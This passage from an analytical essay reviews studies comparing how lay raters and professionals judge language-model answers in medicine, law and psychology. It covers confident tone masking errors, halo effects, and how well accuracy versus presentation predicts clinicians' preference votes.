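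These workers were at least paying attention. When a pair included a text that answered a different request, they gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these texts as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. As in Wu and Aji's accuracy ratings, a bad overall impression seems to have affected how raters judged the facts.

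In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions about tone. One told the model to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if it did not know the subject, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the subject well. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no instruction on tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The pay rate implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when describing these annotations, since their advantage was again care rather than professional knowledge of the subjects.

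| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the authors found more. The crowd's error rate was nearly 60% of the authors' for cautious answers, about 20% for ordinary ones and less than 10% for authoritative ones. Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked about the same share of errors in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), although the authors found somewhat more in the simple ones.

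Some of these numbers are uncertain. The authors knew what they were looking for and concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. With 300 answers spread over five conditions, each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% amounts to seven or eight answers. The tone instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests when told to sound cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. Including or excluding the refusals made little difference to the conclusions. The crowd's own rate, which doesn't depend on the authors' annotations, fell by more than two-thirds between cautious and authoritative answers.

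The result makes it harder to separate missing an error from preferring a style. The formula for a rater's choice adds correctness and style separately, but confident wording appears to shrink C, the difference in correctness that the rater notices. A lay rater might question the 6-gram limit for paracetamol when it is introduced with "I'm not certain, but", and accept the same figure in bold under a heading. Either telling him about the error or rewriting the answer in a hesitant tone could change his label. The first change would count as evidence that he had missed the error, and the second as evidence that style had influenced him. Both conclusions would be true of the same label, so the shares of labels due to missed errors and to style can add up to more than the total.

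More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since raters may find good answers more assertive. They also found that quality scores followed the marked errors more closely when the same workers had just checked for errors. They interpret this as priming, meaning that checking for errors led workers to give them more weight. If so, an employer could get part of what it wants from experts by giving crowdworkers a checklist. But the halo effect could also produce a closer match, because a worker who dislikes an answer may mark more errors in it and give it a lower score.

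Hosking and colleagues didn't ask their "experts" which answers they preferred. Their experiment therefore shows that careful annotators find more errors than a crowd, especially in confidently worded answers, but it doesn't show how the two groups would weigh an error both had noticed.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

An older line of experiments comes closer to testing real domain expertise. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether mentioning the brain makes a poor psychological explanation more convincing. They gave people short descriptions of 18 psychology findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it.

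A good explanation gave a reason for the finding, in this case that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad explanation only restated the finding, by noting that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw these explanations with an added remark that brain scans had traced the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The remark did not help explain the finding. The bad explanations were circular but not factually wrong, so the experiment measures sensitivity to circular reasoning, which is closely related to sensitivity to correctness but not the same.

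The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the novices and the students, but not among the experts, who were less satisfied with good explanations that included it. A semester of study apparently did not protect the students from this effect the way a career protected the experts, although 22 students is a small sample.

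In another series of experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, people compared good and bad explanations directly instead of rating each one, as annotators do when they produce preference labels. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they generally picked the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A preference for polish should do the most damage in conflict pairs like these.

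Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so the extra length might have caused the effect. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that rule out length as the only cause. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, in which irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople.

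The broader effect is less certain. Earlier work had found that irrelevant terms from a more basic science also make explanations more satisfying, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. If people do get used to a kind of polish, a style share measured in one year could be out of date a few years later, even for the same kind of question.

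### Whether experts reward quality more or polish less

A group can give correctness more weight relative to style either by responding more strongly to correctness or by responding less to style. The replication by Väth and colleagues offers some evidence on which of these happens with expertise.

Väth and colleagues recruited 430 people online, including 33 with doctorates in neuroscience or a related field and 51 working in those fields as postdocs, lecturers or professors. Each participant rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the wording of each explanation constant and put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, so the added polish is easier to isolate than Hosking and colleagues' changes in tone.

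The added neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased (p < 0.001). Participants at every level of expertise preferred good explanations. Väth and colleagues had predicted that the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations would grow with expertise, but it did not grow significantly. Taken at face value, these results show that experts were less swayed by the neuroscience than laypeople were, but not that they responded more strongly to the quality of the reasoning.

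The study may have found no difference partly because it had far fewer participants than the planned 1,000. The analysis also treated expertise as a single scale running from no high-school diploma to a professorship, so it estimated a trend over the whole range instead of comparing neuroscientists with everyone else. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), 580 people with graduate training in six scientific fields or philosophy judged explanations containing irrelevant reductive language. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, compared with 0.89 and 0.20 in their own, more mixed sample. The wider gap is consistent with experts being better at telling good explanations from bad, but the two studies also used different materials.

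Even experienced academics gave some of the circular explanations two or three points out of three. Ratings also depended on the finding being explained, varying across the 18 items about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. In a separate classroom experiment, Väth and colleagues gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over several years. Good explanations scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. Bad explanations scored near zero with or without neuroscience. The results differed so much from year to year that this pattern became stable only after about 400 students, twice the number of expert judgments in Wu and Aji's experiment.

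The reason for a higher ratio matters to someone hiring annotators. If neuroscientists merely discount jargon, their labels would keep a model from learning that mentioning the frontal lobe improves an answer. But they might still accept a circular explanation written in plain words, and the model would then learn little about avoiding circular explanations.

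## Medicine and law: the same answers before professionals and lay readers

Wu and Aji's experiment revealed little about professional knowledge because most adults can see that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice. Physicians can often check an answer about gallstones or drug interactions, but few patients can, so several research groups have asked both to rate the same medical answers. The researchers did not plant errors in these answers and relied on professionals to identify the wrong ones. Often, professionals also supplied one of the two sets of ratings being compared.

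### Where patients and physicians agree

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions that people had asked on a German medical website and that specialists on the site's panel had already answered. There were 20 each from trauma surgery, general surgery, otolaryngology, pediatrics and internal medicine. The researchers also put each question to ChatGPT (GPT-4), asked it to write as a physician, and removed phrases that gave away the author.

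Sixty-four patients rated each answer from one to five stars on how empathetic it was and whether it would have helped them. Fifteen physicians, three from each specialty, answered the same two questions about the cases in their field. Only the physicians rated correctness and said whether an answer contained potentially harmful advice.

Both groups preferred ChatGPT's answers. For empathy, the patients gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 stars and the panel's 2.70, while the physicians gave 4.49 and 3.07. Both groups also found ChatGPT's answers more useful, and the patients gave them 4.04 stars against 2.98 for the panel's. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers more correct, at 4.51 stars against 3.55. Many of the 100 pairs were therefore probably aligned, with the same answer better in both tone and correctness, so we can learn little from the groups' agreement about how each weighs tone against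 facts.

Another pair of studies gave the two groups more closely matched questions. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues asked clinicians to judge physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten studies.

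Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, then gave 65 of these pairs to 1,454 Americans from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They asked the same two questions the clinicians had answered, about the quality of the information and the empathy of the reply. Each person read a single reply, imagined being the patient, and was told, sometimes falsely, that a chatbot or a physician had written it. Across both labels, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.07 out of 5 for quality and the physicians' averaged 3.16. Replies scored only about 0.2 points higher when people believed a physician had written them.

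Like the clinicians, the lay readers thus favored ChatGPT's replies, although the clinicians chose between two replies and the lay readers saw only one. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the replies without knowing who wrote them, and the assistants found more reassurance, clearer structure and more medical information in ChatGPT's. Readers looking for either information or reassurance may therefore have had good reason to prefer ChatGPT's replies.

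Across the studies Richter and colleagues reviewed, chatbots had their clearest advantage in empathy. Combining four studies, they found a difference of 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot answer would be rated more empathetic than about 85% of physicians' answers. They didn't combine the results on correctness. They also included both studies with lay raters and studies with clinicians, so the combined figure can't show whether the two groups respond to empathy differently.

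People do not always prefer the more empathetic answer. In one reviewed study of autism questions from a Chinese website, evaluators rated ChatGPT highest for empathy but preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases, ChatGPT's in 34.9%, and a Chinese chatbot's in the rest. Accuracy scores were nearly equal, and the physicians' answers scored slightly higher for usefulness. In another study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis found ChatGPT a little more empathetic than neurologists but were about equally satisfied with both. College graduates in that study were somewhat less likely to prefer ChatGPT, so part of any difference between physicians and patients may come from general education rather than medical training.

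### Answers that a physician flagged

In Armbruster's study, physicians and patients differed on a small number of answers. For 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, at least one of the three physicians in the relevant specialty flagged the answer as potentially harmful. Most of these answers would have led to too much or too little diagnosis or treatment, or explained too little to the patient. The physicians rated the flagged answers lower than the others for both usefulness (3.93 stars compared with 4.59) and correctness (3.84 compared with 4.62). The patients rated the flagged answers as no less useful than the rest. About 20 patients rated each answer, so a drop as large as the physicians' would have been hard to miss.

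Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients can't recognize such dangers on their own. This is plausible, because recognizing them took specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. But the researchers did not ask the patients whether they noticed anything wrong. A patient who saw the danger and still found the answer helpful would have given it the same star rating as one who missed it.

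The contrast with the physicians is also weaker than it looks, because only one of the three specialists objected to 15 of the 16 answers. The specialists raised 17 of a possible 48 flags, so they too usually left these answers unflagged. Those who didn't object may have missed the danger or thought their colleague too strict.

Moreover, the researchers chose the 16 answers because a physician had objected to them, so low ratings from physicians were almost inevitable. If the physicians who didn't object rated these answers like any others, each objector must have taken off about two stars to lower the average by 0.66. The result would then mainly mean that physicians who consider an answer harmful also consider it less useful. In a fairer comparison, one panel of physicians would pick out the harmful answers, and a different panel and the patients would rate them.

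### Whether laypeople accept inaccurate answers as valid

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked laypeople directly whether answers were valid. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an older model, write a second answer to each.

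Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if it received no "no" and at most two "maybes", and 56% of the answers met this standard. Answers with three or more "maybes" counted as low accuracy, so that group contains doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones.

The researchers then selected 30 answers of high accuracy, 30 of low accuracy and 30 by HealthTap's physicians. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten of these without knowing who had written them.

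| Lay readers' ratings | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | HealthTap physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Average length in words | 44 | 40 | 47 |

The physicians doubted the low-accuracy answers, but the lay readers accepted them as valid only eight percentage points less often than the high-accuracy ones. This is better evidence of missed errors than the patients' usefulness scores in Armbruster's study, because a reader who noticed an error but still liked the answer could say so. However, readers may have called an answer valid because they liked it, a halo effect that also seems to have influenced Wu and Aji's crowdworkers.

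Length can't explain why the HealthTap physicians scored lowest, since all three kinds of answer were about equally long. Shekar and colleagues also found no significant differences in emotional tone or in scores on a standard readability formula, and concluded that language had not affected the comparison. But their participants found the physicians' answers significantly harder to understand. One physician, explaining how to tape a football player's fingers, misspelled "circulation" and ran several instructions together, while the model's answer to the same question was tidy. A readability formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths doesn't measure this kind of polish, so answers can match in length and readability score and still differ greatly in style.

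The HealthTap answers are not a standard of correctness either. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the physician answered no and explained the usual treatment, while the model wrote that it might help. But on other questions the physicians' answers were vague or hard to follow, so lay readers who preferred the model's answer to a physician's weren't necessarily choosing the less accurate one.

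### Physicians who know the author

Shekar and colleagues also ran a smaller study with physicians. Three of the four original graders then rated the HealthTap physicians' answers, knowing which answers came from the model. They rated the model's answers much lower than the physicians' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing who wrote them and found no significant difference on any of the three measures.

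Knowing who wrote each answer probably made the physicians harsher toward the model. The two panels consisted of different people, so some of the difference may come from one panel grading more strictly. But strictness alone would lower the scores of both kinds of answer, and here the gap between them changed.

This affects the main experiment, because physicians who knew they were grading a model also sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. They may have marked some sound answers as doubtful. If so, the lay readers who called those answers valid were right, and the experiment overstates how many errors lay readers missed.

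Lay readers also respond to labels. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy answers but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Ruben and colleagues found that a physician's name helped replies by either author. A comparison between professionals and laypeople therefore needs to hide the author's identity from both groups and check that it stays hidden.

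### The same choice with different errors

A German study of drug advice failed to hide the source of each answer, but it distinguishes unusually clearly between what physicians noticed and what they chose. For *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected 70 consecutive questions that hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. Most were about a particular patient, such as whether two of the patient's medicines would interact. The centre's physicians and pharmacists had drafted an answer to each question, and a senior physician had approved it. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5.

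Three physicians, all co-authors of the study, compared the answers. They were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four years, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years. They chose the better answer in each pair and recorded whether they had found any factual error in each answer.

| | Resident, 1 year | Resident, 4 years | Specialist, 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
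| Preferred the centre's answer | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | 32 (45.7%) | 23 (32.9%) | 39 (55.7%) |
| Found an error in the centre's answer | 4 (5.7%) | 5 (7.1%) | 12 (17.1%) |
| Preferred the centre's answer with no error found in ChatGPT's | at least 37 | at least 45 | 31 |

The last row follows from the others. The resident with four years of experience chose the centre's answer 68 times but found factual errors in only 23 of ChatGPT's answers, so at least 45 of those choices can't have depended on such an error.

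Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.943 for the choice of answer and 0.486 for errors. If the researchers calculated the second figure over all 140 answers, any two physicians disagreed about errors in one answer in five. They nearly always chose the same answer even though they found errors in different places.

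Neither error detection nor choice therefore reliably indicates the other. Researchers who saw only the choices might have concluded that the three physicians were equally good at finding errors. The error counts alone might have led them to expect the resident who found the fewest to choose ChatGPT more often, but that resident chose it in only two of 70 cases. Equal choices also don't show that the three gave correctness equal weight, because a preference of 97% to 100% leaves almost no room for a difference in weight to appear.

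Factors other than factual errors could have explained the choices. All three physicians rated the quality of information as very good in the centre's answers and poor in ChatGPT's. They based that rating on a long list of criteria, including whether the answer addressed the individual patient, helped with a clinical decision and avoided irrelevant detail. An answer could fail all three of these without containing a false statement. Better writing is a less likely explanation, because the resident with four years of experience saw no significant difference in language quality and still preferred the centre's answers. A preference for longer answers doesn't explain the choices either, since ChatGPT's had a median of 186 words and the centre's had 77.

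The physicians also recognized ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, so they may have chosen the author they trusted. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the harsher grades from Shekar's informed physicians make it more worrying. But knowing the author does not always lower the chatbot's ratings. In a similar Danish study that Krichevsky and colleagues describe, evaluators who also knew the source rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers as equal to or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases.

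In the table, the specialist found the most errors, but the newer resident found more than the one with four years of experience, so detection did not rise steadily with seniority. With one person at each level, the differences may reflect who was more careful or strict. The raters also sometimes counted an omission as an error, so the figures partly measure completeness. Still, ChatGPT made some serious errors, such as describing Actrapid, a form of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

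Ayers's clinicians preferred ChatGPT to physicians in nearly four-fifths of evaluations, and Krichevsky's physicians almost never did, although both studies used version 3.5. Ayers compared ChatGPT with short Reddit replies to members of the public, while Krichevsky compared it with answers for other professionals, on which experts in Hannover typically spent 30 to 120 minutes each. Krichevsky and colleagues also point out that Ayers's evaluators did not assess factual accuracy. Physicians' preference for one author over another therefore depends heavily on the questions and the competing answers.

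### When the two groups get different questions

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of about 15,000 medical questions and answers for testing language models on African health care. For a sample of 3,000 questions, 58 clinicians and 321 people without clinical training rated answers written by models and by clinicians, without knowing which was which.

The non-clinicians judged whether answers to ordinary health questions were relevant, helpful and suited to the local context, and were instructed not to judge correctness. Clinicians rated correctness, possible harm, omissions and false or irrelevant material. Both groups rated local context, but the non-clinicians considered whether an answer reflected African local context, while the clinicians considered whether it required African local expertise.

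Both groups favored the models' answers to the ordinary health questions, which Olatunji and colleagues attribute partly to the brevity of the clinicians' answers. One sample answer, about which foods and drinks to avoid with a suspected stomach ulcer, is a single sentence listing spicy and acidic foods. The clinicians judged that other clinicians' answers left out more relevant information than the models' did, so the non-clinicians who found the models more helpful may have been responding to completeness rather than style.

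Asking only clinicians about correctness makes sense for testing a model, because it keeps uninformed guesses out of the accuracy scores. But it rules out comparing how well the two groups detect errors or how much weight they give to correctness. If the non-clinicians liked an answer that the clinicians marked as wrong, they might have missed the error, or they might have followed the instruction to ignore it.

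Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, similarly asked clinicians and laypeople different questions. They had models write alternative replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Six clinicians rated the replies for information quality and empathy. Thirty laypeople then rated their satisfaction with the original replies and with those from the model that the clinicians had rated highest. Average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the model's replies and 3.05 for the original ones.

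The researchers report that laypeople's satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' ratings. The laypeople were most satisfied with the model's cardiology replies, whereas the clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest for quality and empathy. But the laypeople's satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that the two groups disagreed.

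Length may have mattered more. The model's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' only 254, or three or four short sentences. Longer replies by clinicians received higher satisfaction scores, but longer replies by the model did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' replies were short enough to lower satisfaction. The pattern fits better with readers wanting enough information, and caring less about length once they have it, than with a general preference for long text. Such a preference should have raised scores for the model's longest replies too. But this explanation doesn't fit the results in internal medicine, where the clinicians' replies were shortest and their length had no relation to satisfaction.

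The clinicians chose the best model before the laypeople saw its replies. This makes sense for a hospital that wants to use the best system, but it removes from the comparison the poorer replies, on which the two groups would have been most likely to disagree.

### Acting on legal advice

Law is similar, since a confident answer can cite the wrong statute and few clients would know. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people in Britain, none recruited for legal expertise. The researchers wrote 18 cases on traffic, planning and property law, based on questions from a Reddit forum. British lawyers with expertise in these fields answered each case, and so did GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

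In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by the model. They rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half knew whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. Among those who didn't know, the model's advice scored 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The scores were 7.42 and 7.30 among those who knew, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, 78 new participants who didn't know who had written the answers also gave the model's advice higher ratings, at 7.08 against 6.82.

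In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each legal answer and did better than chance, so the results do not depend on participants mistaking the model for a lawyer. The model's style may have appealed even to readers who could have identified it. Shekar's participants, by contrast, were right about who had written medical answers only 50% to 53% of the time.

Some of the answers differed in substance as well as style. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its color. The model advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits doesn't need planning permission and that the rules don't restrict material or color, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

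In another case, the questioner referred to a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated the name and explained the supposed offense, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket had probably been issued under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Participants spent about 15 minutes on 20 screens of cases, or roughly 45 seconds each, which is barely enough time to read a case and its answer and too little to look up a statute.

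Schneiders and colleagues asked only laypeople for ratings. Lawyers wrote some of the advice but did not judge the model's, so the experiments can't show whether lawyers would have responded differently or given correctness more weight. The laypeople also rated their confidence, not the legal accuracy of the answers. Some may have trusted the model because they missed its errors. Others may have preferred advice they could follow to an argument about whether a landlord and tenant can change a lease orally.

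The averages also don't separate cases like the fence from cases where the model's advice was equally good. If the model's advantage came mostly from cases where both answers were sound, it would be reasonable for lay readers to choose the clearer one. To check this, independent lawyers would have to grade all 36 answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers could then compare the lay ratings on conflict pairs and aligned pairs.

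### What two panels reveal about weight

The medical studies give reasonably good evidence that laypeople miss errors that at least some physicians find. It is harder to tell how much weight each group gives to the errors it notices. In Armbruster's study, the physicians rated flagged answers 0.78 stars lower for correctness and 0.66 stars lower for usefulness, a drop of about 0.85 stars in usefulness for each star in correctness.

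This calculation isn't possible for the patients, because there is no record of how much less correct the flagged answers seemed to them. Their usefulness ratings did not fall, but if they noticed no difference in correctness, their ratings would have stayed the same however much they valued it.

The 0.85 figure is also an imperfect measure of the weight physicians gave correctness. They gave the flagged answers slightly lower scores for empathy too, even though dangerous advice can be kindly worded. This could be a halo effect, in which physicians who disliked an answer marked it down on everything. There is also no weight for style to compare with the 0.85, because style seldom varied separately from correctness in these studies.

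Shekar's lay readers said whether each answer was valid and how likely they were to follow it, so researchers could compare a reader's willingness to follow answers they considered valid and invalid. If physicians answered the same two questions, researchers could compare the difference between the groups. But people may also call advice invalid because they don't want to follow it, so the comparison would not prove that perceived errors made readers less willing to follow an answer.

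A stronger test would point out the errors, as with the note about the paracetamol limit. A physician who had flagged the gallstone answer could write the note for it, and a lawyer could explain that the planning rules don't limit the fence's color. Separate groups of professionals and laypeople would then see these notes and rate the same answers on the same scale. If the laypeople were still happier than the lawyers to act on the fence advice because it was clearer and friendlier, they would be giving correctness less weight.

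## What clinicians' and other professionals' own votes follow

In the medical comparisons, researchers used professionals' judgments as the standard for assessing lay readers. Physicians are well placed to say which answer is wrong, but their choice of the better answer is a less certain standard because they may also like headings, bold type and long answers. If they do, the gap between their votes and the crowd's will understate how much style affects the crowd's labels. Several projects have recorded large numbers of professionals' votes, and one also asked the voters to rate each answer's accuracy.

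### Votes and ratings by the same clinicians

That project is MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform on which clinicians compare language models' answers to medical questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The questions ranged from short requests for facts to full case descriptions, and about one evaluation in nine involved an image such as an electrocardiogram.

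The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated both answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −2 meant dangerous or seriously misleading content, −1 meant notable problems such as leaving out a key constraint, and +2 meant a strong answer.

For 5,168 votes, Elhassan and colleagues had all the ratings and measurements they needed to compare what the votes followed. They sorted the features of an answer into three groups:

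- "safety", the clinician's ratings of accuracy and harmlessness
- "surface", the answer's length and the clinician's ratings of its clarity and completeness
- "behavior", whether the answer refused to help or advised escalation, which simple text rules detected

They fitted a logistic formula for each group, like the one for a rater's lean, to predict the vote from the differences between the two answers.

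### McFadden's pseudo-R²

To compare the formulas, Elhassan and colleagues used a measure that the economist Daniel McFadden described in 1974:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ℓ(formula) / ℓ(coin toss)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logs of the probabilities the formula gave to the actual votes. A vote adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the formula gave the clinician's choice a 90% chance, and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it gave that choice a 10% chance, so confident mistakes lower the total sharply. A coin toss gives every answer a 50% chance and adds −0.69 per vote. Pseudo-R² is therefore 0 for a formula that predicts only as well as a coin toss, and 1 for a formula that gives every actual vote a probability of 100%.

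Pseudo-R² can be converted to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the formula gives the actual votes, which is 0.5 raised to the power 1 − pseudo-R². Despite its name, it is not a share of variation, and it is not the percentage of votes that the formula predicts correctly.

| Features in the formula | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
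| Length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal, escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Length, clarity and completeness predict the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness do. Refusal and escalation predict almost nothing, but only a few percent of answers contained a refusal or advice to escalate, so these features couldn't explain many votes even if clinicians cared about them.

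### Why "48% against 52%" misleads

Elhassan and colleagues convert these fits into shares (48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface) by dividing each fit by the sum of the three separate fits. That sum is 1.14, far more than the fit of 0.731 for all the features together, because the two main groups overlap and the calculation counts the overlap twice.

Subtraction shows how large the overlap is. Leaving a group out of the full formula lowers the fit by the part that only this group can explain:

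accuracy and harmlessness alone: 0.731 − 0.588 = 0.143

length, clarity and completeness alone: 0.731 − 0.551 = 0.180

shared: 0.731 − 0.143 − 0.180 = 0.408

The shared part is 56% of the fit. It comes from votes where the answer that the clinician rated more accurate or less harmful was also longer, clearer or more complete, so either group of features predicts the same choice. Accuracy and harmlessness account for 75% of the fit if all of the overlap reflects them, and 20% if none of it does. The votes can't narrow this range, and the 48% figure depends on an arbitrary rule for splitting the overlap.

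Elhassan and colleagues repeated the calculation within specialties and found surface shares of 66% in urology, 58% in surgery, 57% in clinical pharmacy and 54% in internal medicine. They conclude that professional knowledge does not weaken the appeal of fluent text. But these shares also count the overlap twice, and no laypeople judged the answers for comparison. The surface share for surgeons could be 58% even if their knowledge had greatly reduced the appeal of fluent text.

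### Votes where the accuracy ratings differed

The ratings allow a more direct comparison. Elhassan and colleagues counted how often clinicians chose an answer they had rated lower than the other answer, and how often they chose one they had rated lower or the same. The rest of this table is calculated from those two counts.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower | Chose the higher-rated answer when ratings differed |
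|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 39.0% of votes the chosen answer was no more accurate than the rejected one. They take this as evidence that a preference vote often carries no information about safety, and they suggest that clinicians sometimes vote for answers because they are persuasive and well formed.

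The same numbers can also be read as showing that clinicians give accuracy a lot of weight. In almost all of that 39.0%, the clinician had given both answers the same accuracy score, so accuracy could not have decided the vote. For example, if two answers about paracetamol both score +2, even a pharmacist who cares most about the right dose has to choose between them on other grounds. When clinicians scored one answer as more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time.

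These ties also limit how well accuracy can predict votes. If clinicians always chose the answer they considered more accurate, a formula based on accuracy alone would perfectly predict the 63.1% of votes where the scores differed but could only guess at the 36.9% where they were equal, so its pseudo-R² would be at most 0.63. Clinicians actually chose the more accurate answer in 97% of the pairs with different scores, which lowers that figure to about 0.50. The reported 0.551, which also draws on harmlessness and the size of the differences, is not far above that. Two answers almost never have exactly the same length, so a formula that includes length can use it to distinguish between the answers in nearly every pair. The surface features could therefore fit the votes slightly better even if clinicians always put accuracy first.

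But the 97% doesn't prove that clinicians put accuracy ahead of presentation. Because the two groups of features overlap so much, the more accurate answer must also have been the better presented one in many pairs, and votes on those pairs can't show which feature a clinician followed. Out of every 1,000 votes, about 631 involved a difference in accuracy, and 21 of those went to the less accurate answer. Assuming all 21 came from conflict pairs, where the more accurate answer was worse presented, clinicians followed presentation over accuracy in a third of those pairs if there were 63, but in only 7% if there were 315. To know which is closer, researchers would have to count the conflict pairs, ideally using a measure of presentation that didn't come from the voters.

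### Ratings that follow the vote

Both readings assume that the accuracy ratings reflect clinicians' judgments of accuracy. A halo effect could undermine that assumption, because the same clinician rated the answers and chose between them. If a physician gives a well-organized answer an extra point for accuracy because she likes it, her vote will appear to follow accuracy.

Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on every other criterion. Elhassan and colleagues infer that inaccurate answers tend to be poor in other ways, and some surely are. But a halo effect, in which a rater's judgment on one criterion influences their scores on others, would produce the same pattern. In Wu and Aji's experiment, where the researchers knew which answers contained errors, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating even among the more careful raters. Clinicians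 may be less prone to this, but there is no reason to assume they are immune.

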